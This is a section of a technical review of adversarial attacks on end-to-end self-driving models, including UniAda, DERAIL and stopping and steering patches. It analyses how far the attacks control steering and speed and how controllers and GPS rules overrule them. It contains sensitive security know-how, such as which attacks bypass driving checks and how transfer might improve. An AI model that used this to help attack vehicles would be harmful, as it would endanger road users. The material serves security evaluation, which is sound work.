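| DeepManeuver | 22.6° / – | 17.0° / – | 0.61° / – |
| DeepBillboard | 20.1° / – | 15.9° / – | 1.13° / – |
| Perturbation Attack | 16.6° / 18.9 km/h | 13.3° / 15.0 km/h | 2.69° / 1.53 km/h |
| FGSM | 1.00° / 10.8 km/h | 0.71° / 7.44 km/h | 1.10° / −0.41 km/h |

The 22.3 km/h figure for CILRS matches the average of the seven clip results, but the 23.0 km/h figure in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with single-output attacks does not.

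These deviations can be compared with the models' ordinary prediction errors. On validation data, CILRS had a mean squared error of 0.0002 for steering and 0.0343 for acceleration. The square roots are 0.014 and 0.185, or roughly 1° and 8.5 km/h after conversion. The steering error under attack is therefore about 30 times the usual error, but the acceleration error is only about 2.6 times. MotionTransformer's usual steering error is about 2.6°, so the 3.54° that UniAda caused is only 1.4 times as large. The comparison is rough, because the validation drives differ from the clips and squaring gives large errors extra weight.

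### What the averages hide

The success rates show how the errors are spread over the frames. The table gives UniAda's rates for steering and acceleration, averaged over the clips.

| Threshold (steering / acceleration) | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5° / 4.6 km/h | 96.3% / 74.7% | 90.5% / 67.8% | 33.5% / 83.7% |
| 14° / 13.8 km/h | 89.5% / 67.4% | 75.3% / 61.1% | 12.3% / 31.6% |
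| 21° / 23.0 km/h | 76.5% / 62.3% | 62.2% / 55.7% | 8.3% / 2.7% |
| 28° / 32.2 km/h | 45.4% / 49.2% | 45.1% / 43.9% | 5.3% / 0% |

These rates match or exceed those of the four older attacks everywhere except at 28° on MotionTransformer, where DeepBillboard reached 6.0 per cent.

On CILRS, the acceleration output rose by more than 32.2 km/h on 49.2 per cent of frames and by no more than 4.6 km/h on 25.3 per cent. Only about a quarter of frames fell in between, so few were close to the average rise of 22.3 km/h. On some frames, the output may have had little or no room to rise. If the model's output was already 95 per cent throttle, the attack could add only 5 points and would count as a failure on that frame, even though the command was close to full throttle.

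The steering errors on CILRS are less polarised. The error exceeds 21° in about three-quarters of frames and 28° in fewer than half. Because the average across all frames is 29.2°, the frames with errors above 28° must average at least 37°.

On MotionTransformer, the 12.3 per cent of frames in which steering shifted by more than 14° contribute at least 2.7° of the 3.54° average shift. In the two-thirds of frames where the shift stayed below the lowest threshold, steering moved to the right by at most 0.2° on average.

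### What the degrees and km/h stand for

The steering thresholds suggested that the raw output runs from −1 to 1 and that 1 stands for 70°. CARLA's documentation supports this, since the simulator accepts steering commands between −1 and 1 and the front wheels of its default car, a Mustang, turn by up to 70°. UniAda's results also fit this scale. All seven of FGSM's steering errors on CILRS are either 0.70° or 1.40°, which is 0.01 or 0.02 times 70°.

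An error of 29.2° is therefore 0.42 of full lock in one simulated car, whose front wheels can turn up to 70°. Most real cars can't turn their front wheels nearly that far. On a car with a limit of 35°, the same command would turn the wheels by about 15°, so the share of full lock is more useful than degrees for comparing vehicles.

The unit km/h is harder to justify. FGSM's acceleration errors on CILR and CILRS, given in km/h, all equal a two-decimal number multiplied by 46, within rounding. For example, 8.74 is 0.19 × 46 and 5.06 is 0.11 × 46. This pattern and the thresholds leave little doubt that Zhang and colleagues multiplied the raw output by 46.

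They say the conversion comes from the data documentation, but Codevilla and colleagues' description of CARLA100 gives no conversion factor. It lists throttle and brake as the pressure on each pedal, and lists the car's forward speed separately.

The factor can't be physically right either. A gain of 22.3 km/h in one 100-millisecond frame would be an acceleration of 62 m/s², more than six times gravity. A car accelerating briskly, at 3 m/s², gains about 1 km/h in that time. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report "steering and speed deviations" of up to 29° and 22 km/h in their abstract. For the speed figure, it would be more accurate to say that the attack raised the acceleration command by an average of 48 per cent of its range.

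MotionTransformer's second output is a speed estimate, so its effect on the car depends on how the controller uses it. An increase of 11.0 km/h would make the car speed up if the controller used the output as its target speed, but slow down if the controller used it as a measurement of the current speed, because the car would seem to be going too fast.

The model's steering angles may not be comparable with CARLA's either. Oinar and Kim trained it on a human driver's steering angles. If these are angles of the steering wheel, and the car has a typical steering ratio of about 15 to 1, an error of 3.54° turns the front wheels by only about a quarter of a degree.

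### Why the older attacks did worse

On the simulated clips, every attack moved the outputs in the intended direction on average. Only UniAda did so on all seven real clips. DeepManeuver shifted MotionTransformer's steering to the left in four clips, DeepBillboard in three and FGSM in one. FGSM also lowered the acceleration output in three clips, and Perturbation Attack in two.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepBillboard goes wrong because it updates its pattern according to the size of the steering error but ignores its sign. They think DeepManeuver generalises poorly to real video because its designers built it for tests in a simulator.

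A success rate alone can hide such failures. DeepManeuver moved MotionTransformer's steering more than 3.5° right on 27.9 per cent of frames, not far below UniAda's 33.5 per cent, and the two attacks tied at the 28° threshold. Yet DeepManeuver's mean error was only 0.61°. If both figures are correct, the steering on the remaining 72 per cent of frames must have moved left by an average of about 3.5° or more.

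An attacker who can choose a new pattern for every frame could use UniAda's pattern each time, so the best possible frame-by-frame attack is at least as strong as UniAda. The adapted versions of FGSM and Perturbation Attack scored low, so they must have been much weaker than the best possible attack. Their low scores therefore don't mean that one pattern per clip works better than one per frame.

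FGSM was especially weak on steering. Its average deviation of 1.00° on CILRS is 0.014 on the raw scale, far below the 0.478 that Wu and colleagues reached on DAVE-2, though they attacked only the steering. In the joint attack, the acceleration output may have dominated FGSM's single step, since FGSM still raised that output by 10.8 km/h.

Zhang and colleagues ran the older attacks with the best settings from the original papers. Those settings had been chosen for other networks and, in some cases, for billboards. Better-tuned versions might have come closer to UniAda, so the comparison is weak evidence that UniAda is the best available method. This doesn't affect the size of the deviations UniAda itself caused.

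### Does a pattern work on another model?

In all of these tests, the researchers computed the pattern on the model they attacked. They also added the patterns computed on CILRS to the input of CILR. UniAda's patterns caused larger steering errors than DeepManeuver's and Perturbation Attack's in six of the seven clips, and larger acceleration errors than Perturbation Attack's in five. But Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer as weak for all three attacks.

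The transfer is weak even though the two models learned from the same dataset and differ in design only by the speed estimate. A pattern that loses much of its effect between these two will probably lose at least as much on a model with a different architecture. It might even fail on a second copy of CILRS trained with another random seed, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

An attacker who can't get the exact weights of the car's network would therefore need a method that transfers better. Zhang and colleagues leave for later work two candidates from research on classifiers: more advanced ways of calculating the gradient, and random transformations of the images during the search.

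### How much control do the deviations give?

Full controllability means passing four tests: the attacker can choose which way each output moves, choose how far it moves, move both outputs on the same frame, and keep doing this from frame to frame.

All 42 of UniAda's clip averages, across the three models and both outputs, have the intended sign, but Zhang and colleagues tried only one combination of directions. Individual frames may still have moved the wrong way, since speed did not rise by even 4.6 km/h in 32.2 per cent of frames on CILR.

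Zhang and colleagues did not test the other three combinations. On a straight road, pushing the steering left is probably about as easy as pushing it right. It is less certain that an attack could slow the car as easily as speed it up. The car comes to a stop in six of the seven simulated clips, so the acceleration output is probably already close to zero on many frames. If the output can't go below zero, an attack could barely lower it on those frames. A fair test would need clips in which the car is accelerating or driving at a steady speed.

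UniAda has no target values, so the attacker has little control over the size of the errors. With the same settings, the average steering error on CILRS ranged from 18.6° in the clip with the black car to 41.9° at the red light. On MotionTransformer it ranged from 0.74° to 8.15°. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on the scene, which the attacker doesn't choose.

An attacker might be able to reduce both errors by using a smaller budget. On a linear model, halving the perturbation halves both errors. Real networks may respond less evenly, as DAVE-2 did to Wu and colleagues' universal perturbation. Zhang and colleagues show example images for several budgets but report errors for only one budget per type of video, so their results don't show how the errors change with budget. Scaling the finished patterns up and down would be an easy way to measure this. A single scale factor would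 still change both errors together, so an attacker who wants a sharp turn with only a little extra throttle would need another way to set them separately.

Zhang and colleagues counted steering and acceleration separately, so their published success rates give only a range for how often both outputs move on the same frame. On CILRS at the lowest thresholds, the attack fails on steering in 3.7 per cent of frames and succeeds on acceleration in 74.7 per cent. It therefore succeeds on both in at least 74.7 − 3.7 = 71.0 per cent of frames and at most 74.7 per cent. The same arithmetic gives a range for every pair of thresholds.

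| Both outputs exceed | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5° and 4.6 km/h | 71.0–74.7% | 58.3–67.8% | 17.2–33.5% |
| 14° and 13.8 km/h | 56.9–67.4% | 36.4–61.1% | 0–12.3% |
| 21° and 23.0 km/h | 38.8–62.3% | 17.9–55.7% | 0–2.7% |
| 28° and 32.2 km/h | 0–45.4% | 0–43.9% | 0% |

On CILRS, the attack certainly causes small errors in both outputs on most frames. The rates put almost no limit on how often large errors in both outputs coincide. For example, if ten of 20 frames had large steering errors and ten had large acceleration errors, these could be the same ten frames or entirely different ones. If the two kinds of error were statistically independent, both would exceed the highest thresholds on about 22 per cent of CILRS frames.

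The design of the attack also doesn't show whether the large steering and acceleration errors occur on the same frames. With fixed weights, a large steering error on one frame and a large acceleration error on another lower UniAda's total loss by as much as the same two errors on a single frame. Zhang and colleagues could find the true joint rate by counting the frames on which both outputs exceed their thresholds, which wouldn't require a new attack.

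Success rates also don't measure how long a deviation persists because, like UniAda's loss, they don't depend on the order of the frames. In a clip of 22 frames, a rate of 45 per cent means ten successes, which could form an unbroken second of hard steering or alternate with failures. At the 3.5° threshold this hardly matters for CILRS, since a rate of 96.3 per cent leaves few gaps. For larger errors, the longest unbroken run of successes would be more informative than the rate.

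Six of the seven simulated clips are also shorter than the 5 seconds that unwanted acceleration took, on average, to create a hazard in Zhou and colleagues' 2022 tests.

### How far do the results generalise?

These results cannot show why the steering error is so much smaller on real video, because the tests on real and simulated clips used different images, models and budgets. The real clips had the larger budget, which should have made the attack stronger, so the cause is more likely the images or the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model, because MotionTransformer also receives optical flow, which they left unchanged. In a car, however, software would compute the flow from the altered camera images, so the flow would change too, and this could make the attack stronger or weaker. Only a test with recomputed flow, or a test of a second model on the same real clips, could separate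 these explanations.

The clean outputs may not be equally reliable either. Codevilla and colleagues recorded all of CARLA100 in one simulated town, so every clip for CILR and CILRS comes from the town in their training data. MotionTransformer was trained only on Udacity's footage, but four of its seven clips come from other cameras and roads. Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy only on Udacity's data. If the model already steers badly on the other four clips, the deviation from its clean output is a poor measure of how much worse the attack makes its driving.

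All three models are also fairly old, and none of them outputs waypoints, as most of the newer driving systems do.

Zhang and colleagues also scored each pattern on the same frames they had used to compute it, which is a more basic limit. For CILRS, the search can adjust 52,800 pixel values to change at most 132 output values, two for each of 18 to 66 frames. It could therefore find a pattern that exploits accidental details of those frames and has much less effect on others.

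The researchers could test whether a pattern works on frames it was not computed from by computing it on the first half of a clip and scoring it on the second. Splitting the clip into odd and even frames would be too easy a test, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. Scoring the pattern on a second recording of the same junction, with different traffic and a slightly different path, would be closer to what an attacker faces. Without such a test, the 29.2° and 22.3 km/h are the deviations an attacker can cause with advance knowledge of every frame, but a car that responds to the attack soon leaves the recorded path and sees frames the attacker never had.

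## Does changing the model's outputs give control of the moving car?

An attacker who changes a driving model's outputs can often stop the car or make it leave its lane, but can much less often choose where it goes. One reason is that each error moves the car and so changes the next image, and the model may then correct the error or make it worse. The other is that many driving systems pass the model's output through controllers and rules that can override it. In simulation, Wong and colleagues stopped all three driving systems they attacked, but their steering patches failed against both systems for which they report results.

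### How feedback changes an error

Suppose an attack adds a constant angle b to the front wheels, while the model keeps steering back towards the middle of the lane. The wheels are then at an angle of

δ = b − k·y − h·θ

Here y is the car's distance from the middle of the lane, θ is the angle between the car and the lane, and k and h describe how strongly the model reacts to each. If the car settles, it drives parallel to the lane with its wheels straight. Both θ and δ are then zero, which gives

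y = b / k

If the model steers back by 5° for every metre off centre (a made-up value), a push of 3.5° leaves the car 0.7 metres off centre. The car in the earlier table reaches the lane line at 0.85 metres, so it just stays in its lane. Without the correction, it would reach the line in less than a second. The correction would balance a push of 29.2°, UniAda's average on CILRS, only at 5.8 metres from the centre, far outside the lane.

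An attack that forces the steering to a fixed value stops the model from correcting the car's course, because the output no longer depends on where the car is. An attack that only shifts the output can therefore look equally strong on recorded frames but have a very different effect on the road.

Feedback can also make an error worse. A model that learned from an expert's driving has seen few images from the wrong side of the road, so its mistakes tend to grow once an attack has moved the car there. *AD²* (2026) warns that errors can cascade this way and notes that few researchers have tested attacks on end-to-end systems in a closed loop.

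### How well do errors on recorded images predict bad driving?

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested 45 steering models that the team had trained, all built on the 2017 conditional imitation learning network. It compared each model's squared steering error on recorded images with the share of simulated trips the model completed. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between steering error and trip completion among the better half of the models was 0.39, so the recorded error accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in success.

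Two models with similar average errors drove very differently. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A short, large error in a bend can cause a crash but hardly changes the average error over hours of video.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recorded images included views from two side cameras, which show how a model reacts when the car isn't facing along the expert's path. Using absolute instead of squared errors gave 0.61. Adding up errors over several frames didn't improve the correlation further, although a lasting error in one direction should be more dangerous than one that alternates, so even a sensible-looking measure of danger needs to be checked against actual driving.

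In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) ran Autumn and Chauffeur, two steering models from Udacity's competition, through 50 random simulated scenarios. They counted a model's steering error on recorded images as large if it averaged at least 2.5°, and a drive as unacceptable if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

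| Model | Unacceptable drives when the error was small | Unacceptable drives when the error was large |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 22 of 26 | 24 of 24 |
| Chauffeur | 17 of 26 | 24 of 24 |

The two tests gave different results in 44 per cent of scenarios for Autumn and 34 per cent for Chauffeur, and the results from recorded images were always the more favourable ones. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, but the errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre.

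Every scenario with a large error also had an unacceptable drive, which suggests that a deviation as large as UniAda's would be dangerous in a moving car. But Autumn drove unacceptably in 46 of 50 scenarios. Even if error size made no difference, its four acceptable drives would all fall in the small-error group by chance about 6 per cent of the time. For Chauffeur's nine acceptable drives, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, so the evidence from that model is much stronger. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), an extended study, reached the same conclusions.

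Newer recorded-image tests check whether a planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores on one such test with scores from a closed-loop simulator. The rank correlation was 0.90 across eight driving systems. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the simulator scores across seven systems. A value of −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with better driving. Both correlations are rough because there were so few systems. Still, researchers who can test an attack only on recorded images could learn more by checking the altered plan for collisions and road departures than by reporting an average deviation.

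Even the newer tests miss many failures. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent driving models on ordinary turns, with no attacker. Four of the models had scores on recorded frames, where they planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully. In closed-loop simulators built from real recordings, the same four completed only 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and simulator.

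### A few degrees at the wrong moment

Gao and colleagues looked for the point where good and bad drives diverge. In one of the simulators, they began each turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, heading and speed. Some starts were 25 metres before the junction, with the heading off by 3° or the speed off by 1 metre per second. The models had corrected these errors by the time the car was 10 metres from the junction, but inside the junction the models often corrected too little.

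The researchers rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to turns that a model normally completed. Three models then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. The first two failed only when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, and the third only when it pointed towards the outside. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The researchers also forced a wrong plan on the car for half a second inside the junction. This turned the car by 3° to 6°, and most of the resulting failures were on the same side as in the rotation test.

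A brief attack might therefore be enough at a junction, even if the model would correct the same error on a straight road. This is an inference, because the wrong plans didn't come from altered images. If it is right, an average over a whole clip is a poor measure of danger, since a few badly timed frames could matter more than all the others.

UniAda's steering error on CILRS is large enough to turn a car much further than 4°. Under the simple car model used earlier, a car travelling at 5 metres per second with its front wheels at 29.2° would turn by about 6° in a tenth of a second and 30° in half a second. By then, the car would be off the recorded path. It would probably leave the road if the pattern still worked; otherwise, the model would have to recover from a position that was rare in its training data.

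### Which measure of an attack matches the car's path?

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues attacked a model while it was driving in the CARLA simulator. They painted black lines on the road that anyone could see but that looked like skid marks. Their main target was the 2017 conditional imitation learning network. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights, but has to be able to run many simulated drives with it, because a search method uses the result of each drive to choose the next pattern of lines.

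The researchers compared three objectives for this search:

- The steering sum adds up the steering angles over all frames in which the lines are visible. The attacker maximises it to send the car right and minimises it to send the car left.
- The path deviation measures how far the car's positions are from those on a clean drive.
- The absolute steering difference adds up how much the steering differs from the clean drive on each frame, ignoring the direction.

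The table shows how many of the 600 drives in each search led to a traffic infraction, such as entering the opposite lane. The share with a collision is in brackets.

| Objective | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 81.8% (0%) | 1.0% (0%) | 27.8% (9.5%) |
| Path deviation | 35.4% (0%) | 76.2% (2.5%) | 42.8% (24.0%) |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8% (0%) | 77.3% (7.5%) | 100% (95.2%) |

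These figures include every pattern tried during the search, so they measure how well each objective guided the search, not how reliable a finished attack would be.

The steering sum did worst on the straight road, where it was nearly the same for a clean drive, a failed attack and a successful attack. In the successful attack, the lines first made the car steer off its path. The model then steered back, so the two turns cancelled in the sum, even though the car had already left its lane.

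At constant speed, the sum of the steering angles shows roughly how far the car has turned, but not where it is. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second turns its front wheels 3.5° to the right for one second and then 3.5° to the left for one second. The sum is zero and the car ends up pointing in its original direction, but about 2.3 metres further to the right. The absolute steering difference counts both halves of this manoeuvre, but an attacker who uses it can no longer choose between left and right.

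UniAda's mean error is also a signed average. On recorded frames, the model never has to steer back, so nothing cancels the push to the right. In a closed loop, steering back could bring the average close to zero even if the attack put the car in the wrong lane. A closed-loop test of UniAda would therefore also have to measure the car's path.

On the left turn, the steering sums were again similar, but the successful attack also changed the throttle, so the car sped up and got further along the road. The search had scored only the steering, so the change in speed was a side effect. Boloor and colleagues don't say how large the change was, but it shows that an attack chosen only for its effect on steering can also alter the car's speed.

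In a separate experiment, they tried to make the car take a different exit at a three-way junction. As the target, they used steering angles recorded on a drive where the navigation command was to take that exit. An attack counted as successful only if the car took that exit without an infraction.

| Correct route | Attacker's route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
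| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0% |

Causing an infraction was much easier than rerouting the car. The searches against right turns produced a collision in up to 95.2 per cent of drives, but none of the rerouting attacks succeeded more than about a quarter of the time. One large error may be enough to crash a car, whereas rerouting it requires the attacker to control how far the steering moves and to keep doing so from frame to frame, which are two of the four tests of controllability.

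### Systems that can overrule the model

The network that Boloor and colleagues attacked controls the car directly, but in many systems other software determines the final commands. Research on modular systems had already shown how much the rest of the system can change an attack's effect. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks and defences for autonomous driving, found that 74.6 per cent of the studies it covered had tested only the component under attack. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) then tested representative attacks that hide objects from a detector. None affected the driving in a closed loop until the researchers redesigned the attacks for the whole system.

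Wong and colleagues did a similar test for end-to-end driving. They ran three agents (the CARLA leaderboard's term for complete driving systems) with their original code and weights. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which PID controllers turn into commands, while Rails outputs the commands directly. The attacker places a patch in the scene, but can't change it during the attack or interfere with the GPS signal. They tested the agents on a straight road and a right turn in Town 2, one of CARLA's maps. Without a patch, all three agents drove both without an infraction.

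In tests on the straight road, the stopping patches made the car stop with all three agents, and it never finished its route. With TCP, the result was the same in three repeats, and a patch of random noise didn't stop the car. However, the researchers had switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which bleached its colours, and a real patch would have to work in changing light.

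The steering patches targeted a specific speed and angle together. They were meant to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and make it go straight at the right turn. They changed the direction of the predicted waypoints, but the car stayed on its route.

The main cause was the rules that make TCP and NEAT steer toward the next GPS target when the waypoints point too far away from it. Wong and colleagues repeated the attack with these rules disabled. They also bypassed the network by setting its aim angle, the direction computed from the waypoints, to a constant left turn.

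| Test | TCP | NEAT | Rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping patch | Car stops | Car stops | Car stops |
| Steering patch | Overruled | Overruled | Not reported |
| Steering patch, rules disabled | Car leaves its lane | Car still turns right | Not reported |
| Constant aim angle | Overruled | Overruled | Not reported |
| Constant aim angle, rules disabled | Car leaves its lane | Car leaves its lane | Not reported |

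The test with the constant aim angle shows that a stronger patch wouldn't have helped at these locations, because the rules overrode the network's output even when it was always a left turn. A smaller deviation might not trigger the rules, but it isn't known whether it could still take the car out of its lane.

Wong and colleagues suspect that NEAT's PID controller explains why the patch still failed there with the rules disabled. But the patch had only weakened the predicted right turn, so the car could be expected to steer somewhat to the right anyway. A controller can also hide a weakened turn. For example, if it turned the wheel fully for every aim angle above 40°, reducing the angle from 70° to 50° would not change the steering. The controller doesn't block every wrong direction, since it carried out the constant left turn.

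The researchers also estimate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of Town 2's locations. They base this on the leaderboard's navigation routes, not on attacking the agent at each one. Attacks could also fail in the remaining locations, where the rules may still intervene or the patch may fail for other reasons.

Controllers can also affect a car's path when there is no attack. When Gao and colleagues replaced one simulator's controller with another type, the model they had trained completed only half as many turns and ran off on a different side. An attack that works with one controller may therefore fail with another, even if the network is the same.

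### Was speed easier to take over than direction?

For TCP and NEAT, stopping the car was clearly easier than steering it out of its lane. The most direct explanation is that the agents check steering and speed differently. A GPS target shows which way the car should go, so a rule can use it to detect a wrong turn, but not to tell whether the car should be moving, since there may be a red light or a pedestrian ahead.

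Feedback probably helps a stopping attack too. Once the car stops in front of the patch, the camera keeps recording almost the same image, so the attack can continue indefinitely. A steering attack changes the camera's view as soon as it works, and may move the patch out of sight. Stopping the car also requires less precision, and Wong and colleagues found that smaller patches were enough.

Although attacks stopped the car, none of these tests shows that an attacker could make it go faster or hold a chosen speed. The steering attack at the right turn did include a speed target, but Wong and colleagues report only the aim angle, the steering and the car's position, so it is unknown whether the speed part worked. The stopping results are only indirect evidence about UniAda, because UniAda pushes the acceleration output upwards.

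The number of tests is also small. The stopping result comes from three agents at one location, and the steering result from two agents and two locations, all in one simulated town. That is enough to prove that rules can defeat a steering attack that has fooled the network, but not to estimate how often this would happen on other roads or in commercial cars, whose software may have different checks.

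Other systems are less resistant to steering attacks. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), a patch on the road pushed a simulated car running OpenPilot sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough to cross the lane line, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 metres per second. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that most attacks that cause a wrong steering angle make the vehicle lose its path.

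The difference between speed and direction therefore more likely comes from the checks in a particular system than from the outputs themselves. The cruise control attack described earlier supports this, because it succeeded much less often when the emergency brake had its own camera. That camera protected the speed by providing independent information, as GPS did for the direction in TCP and NEAT.

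A steering patch against Rails would be a good test of this explanation. Rails doesn't receive GPS targets and has no waypoints for a controller to follow, so a wrong steering command should reach the wheels. If steering were still harder to take over than speed, the cause would have to be in the network or in the feedback from the road.

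## What changes when the model plans a trajectory?

When a model plans a trajectory, one list of waypoints sets both steering and speed, so an attack that moves the waypoints often changes both. The two attacks on planners described here are designed to degrade the whole plan, and their headline results don't separate steering errors from speed errors. The stronger one, DERAIL, raised the share of plans that end in a collision to between 26 and 51 per cent. Attacks on driving models that answer in words target either a speed decision, such as "accelerate", or a steering decision, such as "turn right", but not both at once.

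### One list of points, two controls

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second plans four waypoints straight ahead, half a second apart. The length of each segment sets the speed and its direction sets the steering. The table shows what happens when an attack moves the waypoints. The path error is the waypoints' average distance from their original positions.

| Change | Waypoints (metres forward, metres right) | Speed | Direction | Path error |
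|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) (10, 0) (15, 0) (20, 0) | 10 m/s | 0° | 0 m |
| Sideways shift | (5, 1) (10, 2) (15, 3) (20, 4) | 10.2 m/s | 11.3° right | 2.5 m |
| Wider spacing | (6, 0) (12, 0) (18, 0) (24, 0) | 12 m/s | 0° | 2.5 m |
| Closer spacing | (4, 0) (8, 0) (12, 0) (16, 0) | 8 m/s | 0° | 2.5 m |
| Sideways and wider | (6, 1) (12, 2) (18, 3) (24, 4) | 12.2 m/s | 9.5° right | 3.5 m |

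Shifting a waypoint sideways also lengthens the segments between waypoints slightly, which raises the planned speed a little. The same shift turns the path less when the waypoints are farther apart, because the car travels farther in the same time.

Steering and speed are more tightly coupled in a bend. If a 5-metre segment points 45° to the right, moving its far end 1 metre straight ahead lengthens it to 5.8 metres and turns it to 38°. The car would speed up and turn less sharply. Moving a waypoint also changes the segment that follows it. Moving the third waypoint on the straight path 2 metres forward gives planned speeds of 10, 10, 14 and 6 metres per second, so the car would accelerate sharply and then brake.

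Since both waypoint coordinates are in metres, the attacker no longer has to balance degrees against km/h. But weights still matter, because a metre sideways can take the car over the lane line while a metre forward is often harmless. Controllers and rules can also still overrule the waypoints.

### Noise between the modules

*Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks UniAD, a planner built as one network with modules that track other road users, map the road, predict how everyone will move and plan the car's path. The attack adds noise to the camera images and to four sets of numbers that the modules pass on: the tracked road users, the map, the predicted movements and the car's own intended movement.

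To compute the noise, the attack adds up the training losses for tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy (which areas other objects will fill) and planning. It then takes ten gradient steps to increase this sum, with a penalty for large noise. The attacker is therefore trying to cause large errors in all five tasks, not to make the car follow a particular path.

Wang and colleagues compared this attack with two that change only the images, adapted from Wu, Yunas and colleagues' work on DAVE-2, with a budget of 8. They tested all three on recordings of real drives. Here the path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the car took over the next three seconds.

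| Attack | Path error | Plans with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One image pattern for all frames | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| New image pattern for each frame | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Noise on images and between modules | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The attack in the last row requires the ability to rewrite numbers inside the running network. Someone with that much access could probably replace the finished path instead, so the two image attacks are more relevant to a car's security. The universal pattern, the closest to UniAda, hardly changed the plans.

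The path error combines steering and speed. In the waypoint example, the error is 2.5 metres whether the waypoints shift sideways and take the car out of its lane, spread apart and speed it up, or move closer together and slow it down. Both measures also depend on how they are calculated. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) computes them in two ways because UniAD's protocol differs from that of two other planners.

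### Planners that choose from a list

*Off the Rails* introduced DERAIL in June 2026 to attack planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. A network scores each candidate using the camera images, and the planner picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose a safe path scores 2.0 and a faster, unsafe one scores 1.9. An altered image that lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06 makes the planner switch paths, and the planned speed jumps. In a model that outputs a speed directly, such a small change might move the speed only slightly.

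A fixed list also limits the attacker, who can only produce combinations of direction and speed on or near it. Of the four planners in the study, DiffusionDrive starts from 20 candidates and refines them, while GTRS-DP has 4,096, GTRS-Aug 8,192 and GTRS-Dense 16,384. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether each candidate would cause a collision or leave the road, but these predictions come from the same altered images.

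*Off the Rails* includes a proof that a large enough change in the image features will make the planner switch, but its experiments are better evidence. The proof relies on an upper limit on how fast the scores can change, which gives a lower bound on the change needed but doesn't show that a change of that size will work.

Selecting the highest-scoring path gives the attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the scores usually doesn't change which path is selected. DERAIL therefore computes its loss on an average of the candidate paths, weighted toward those with higher scores. The planner still selects a single path in the tests.

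### A safety loss made of steering and speed terms

DERAIL maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

forward = average of xₜ − γ · Σ|yₜ|

sideways = average of |yₜ| + μ · max|yₜ|

braking = −(average of Δₜ) + λ · Σ(Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁)²

Here xₜ and yₜ are the forward and sideways positions of waypoint t, Δₜ is the distance from that waypoint to the next, and γ, μ and λ are weights. The forward term rewards a long, straight path. The sideways term rewards a path that strays to either side, with extra weight on its furthest point. The braking term rewards short, uneven segments.

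*Off the Rails* calls this a safety-violating objective, but none of its terms includes another car, a pedestrian or the edge of the road. The terms are steering and speed objectives written for waypoints, and they partly conflict. The forward term lengthens the path while the braking term shortens it, and the forward term also penalises the sideways movement that the second term rewards.

DERAIL thus pushes steering and speed together, but the attacker can't set a value for either. The absolute values also prevent the attacker from choosing between left and right. Of the attacks covered here, only Wong and colleagues' steering attack has a target for each control.

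### How much damage did it do?

DERAIL was tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real drives. The attack altered only the front camera's image, using 20 steps to compute a new perturbation for each frame with a budget of 8. NAVSIM scores each plan from 0 to 1, and a plan that leaves the road or causes a collision can score 0.

| Planner | Score: clean / attacked | Drop in score | Collisions: clean / attacked | Off-road: clean / attacked |
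|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 / 0.37 | 60% | 1.0% / 38.4% | 2.0% / 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 / 0.16 | 80% | 11.3% / 50.7% | 3.5% / 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 / 0.22 | 73% | 9.5% / 45.0% | 0.4% / 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 / 0.50 | 40% | 7.9% / 25.8% | 1.0% / 10.5% |

The highest collision rate in this test is 50.7 per cent. The study's conclusion gives it as 60.4 per cent, but that is GTRS-DP's off-road rate.

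DERAIL has a 100 per cent success rate on all four planners, which is not very informative because any fall in the score counts as a success. In a test on a single drive, a randomly textured patch also reached 100 per cent on two planners.

Three other attacks maximise the planner's own training loss or disturb its image features. The most effective of them lowered the score by 19 to 46 per cent, depending on the planner. DERAIL lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1 times as much.

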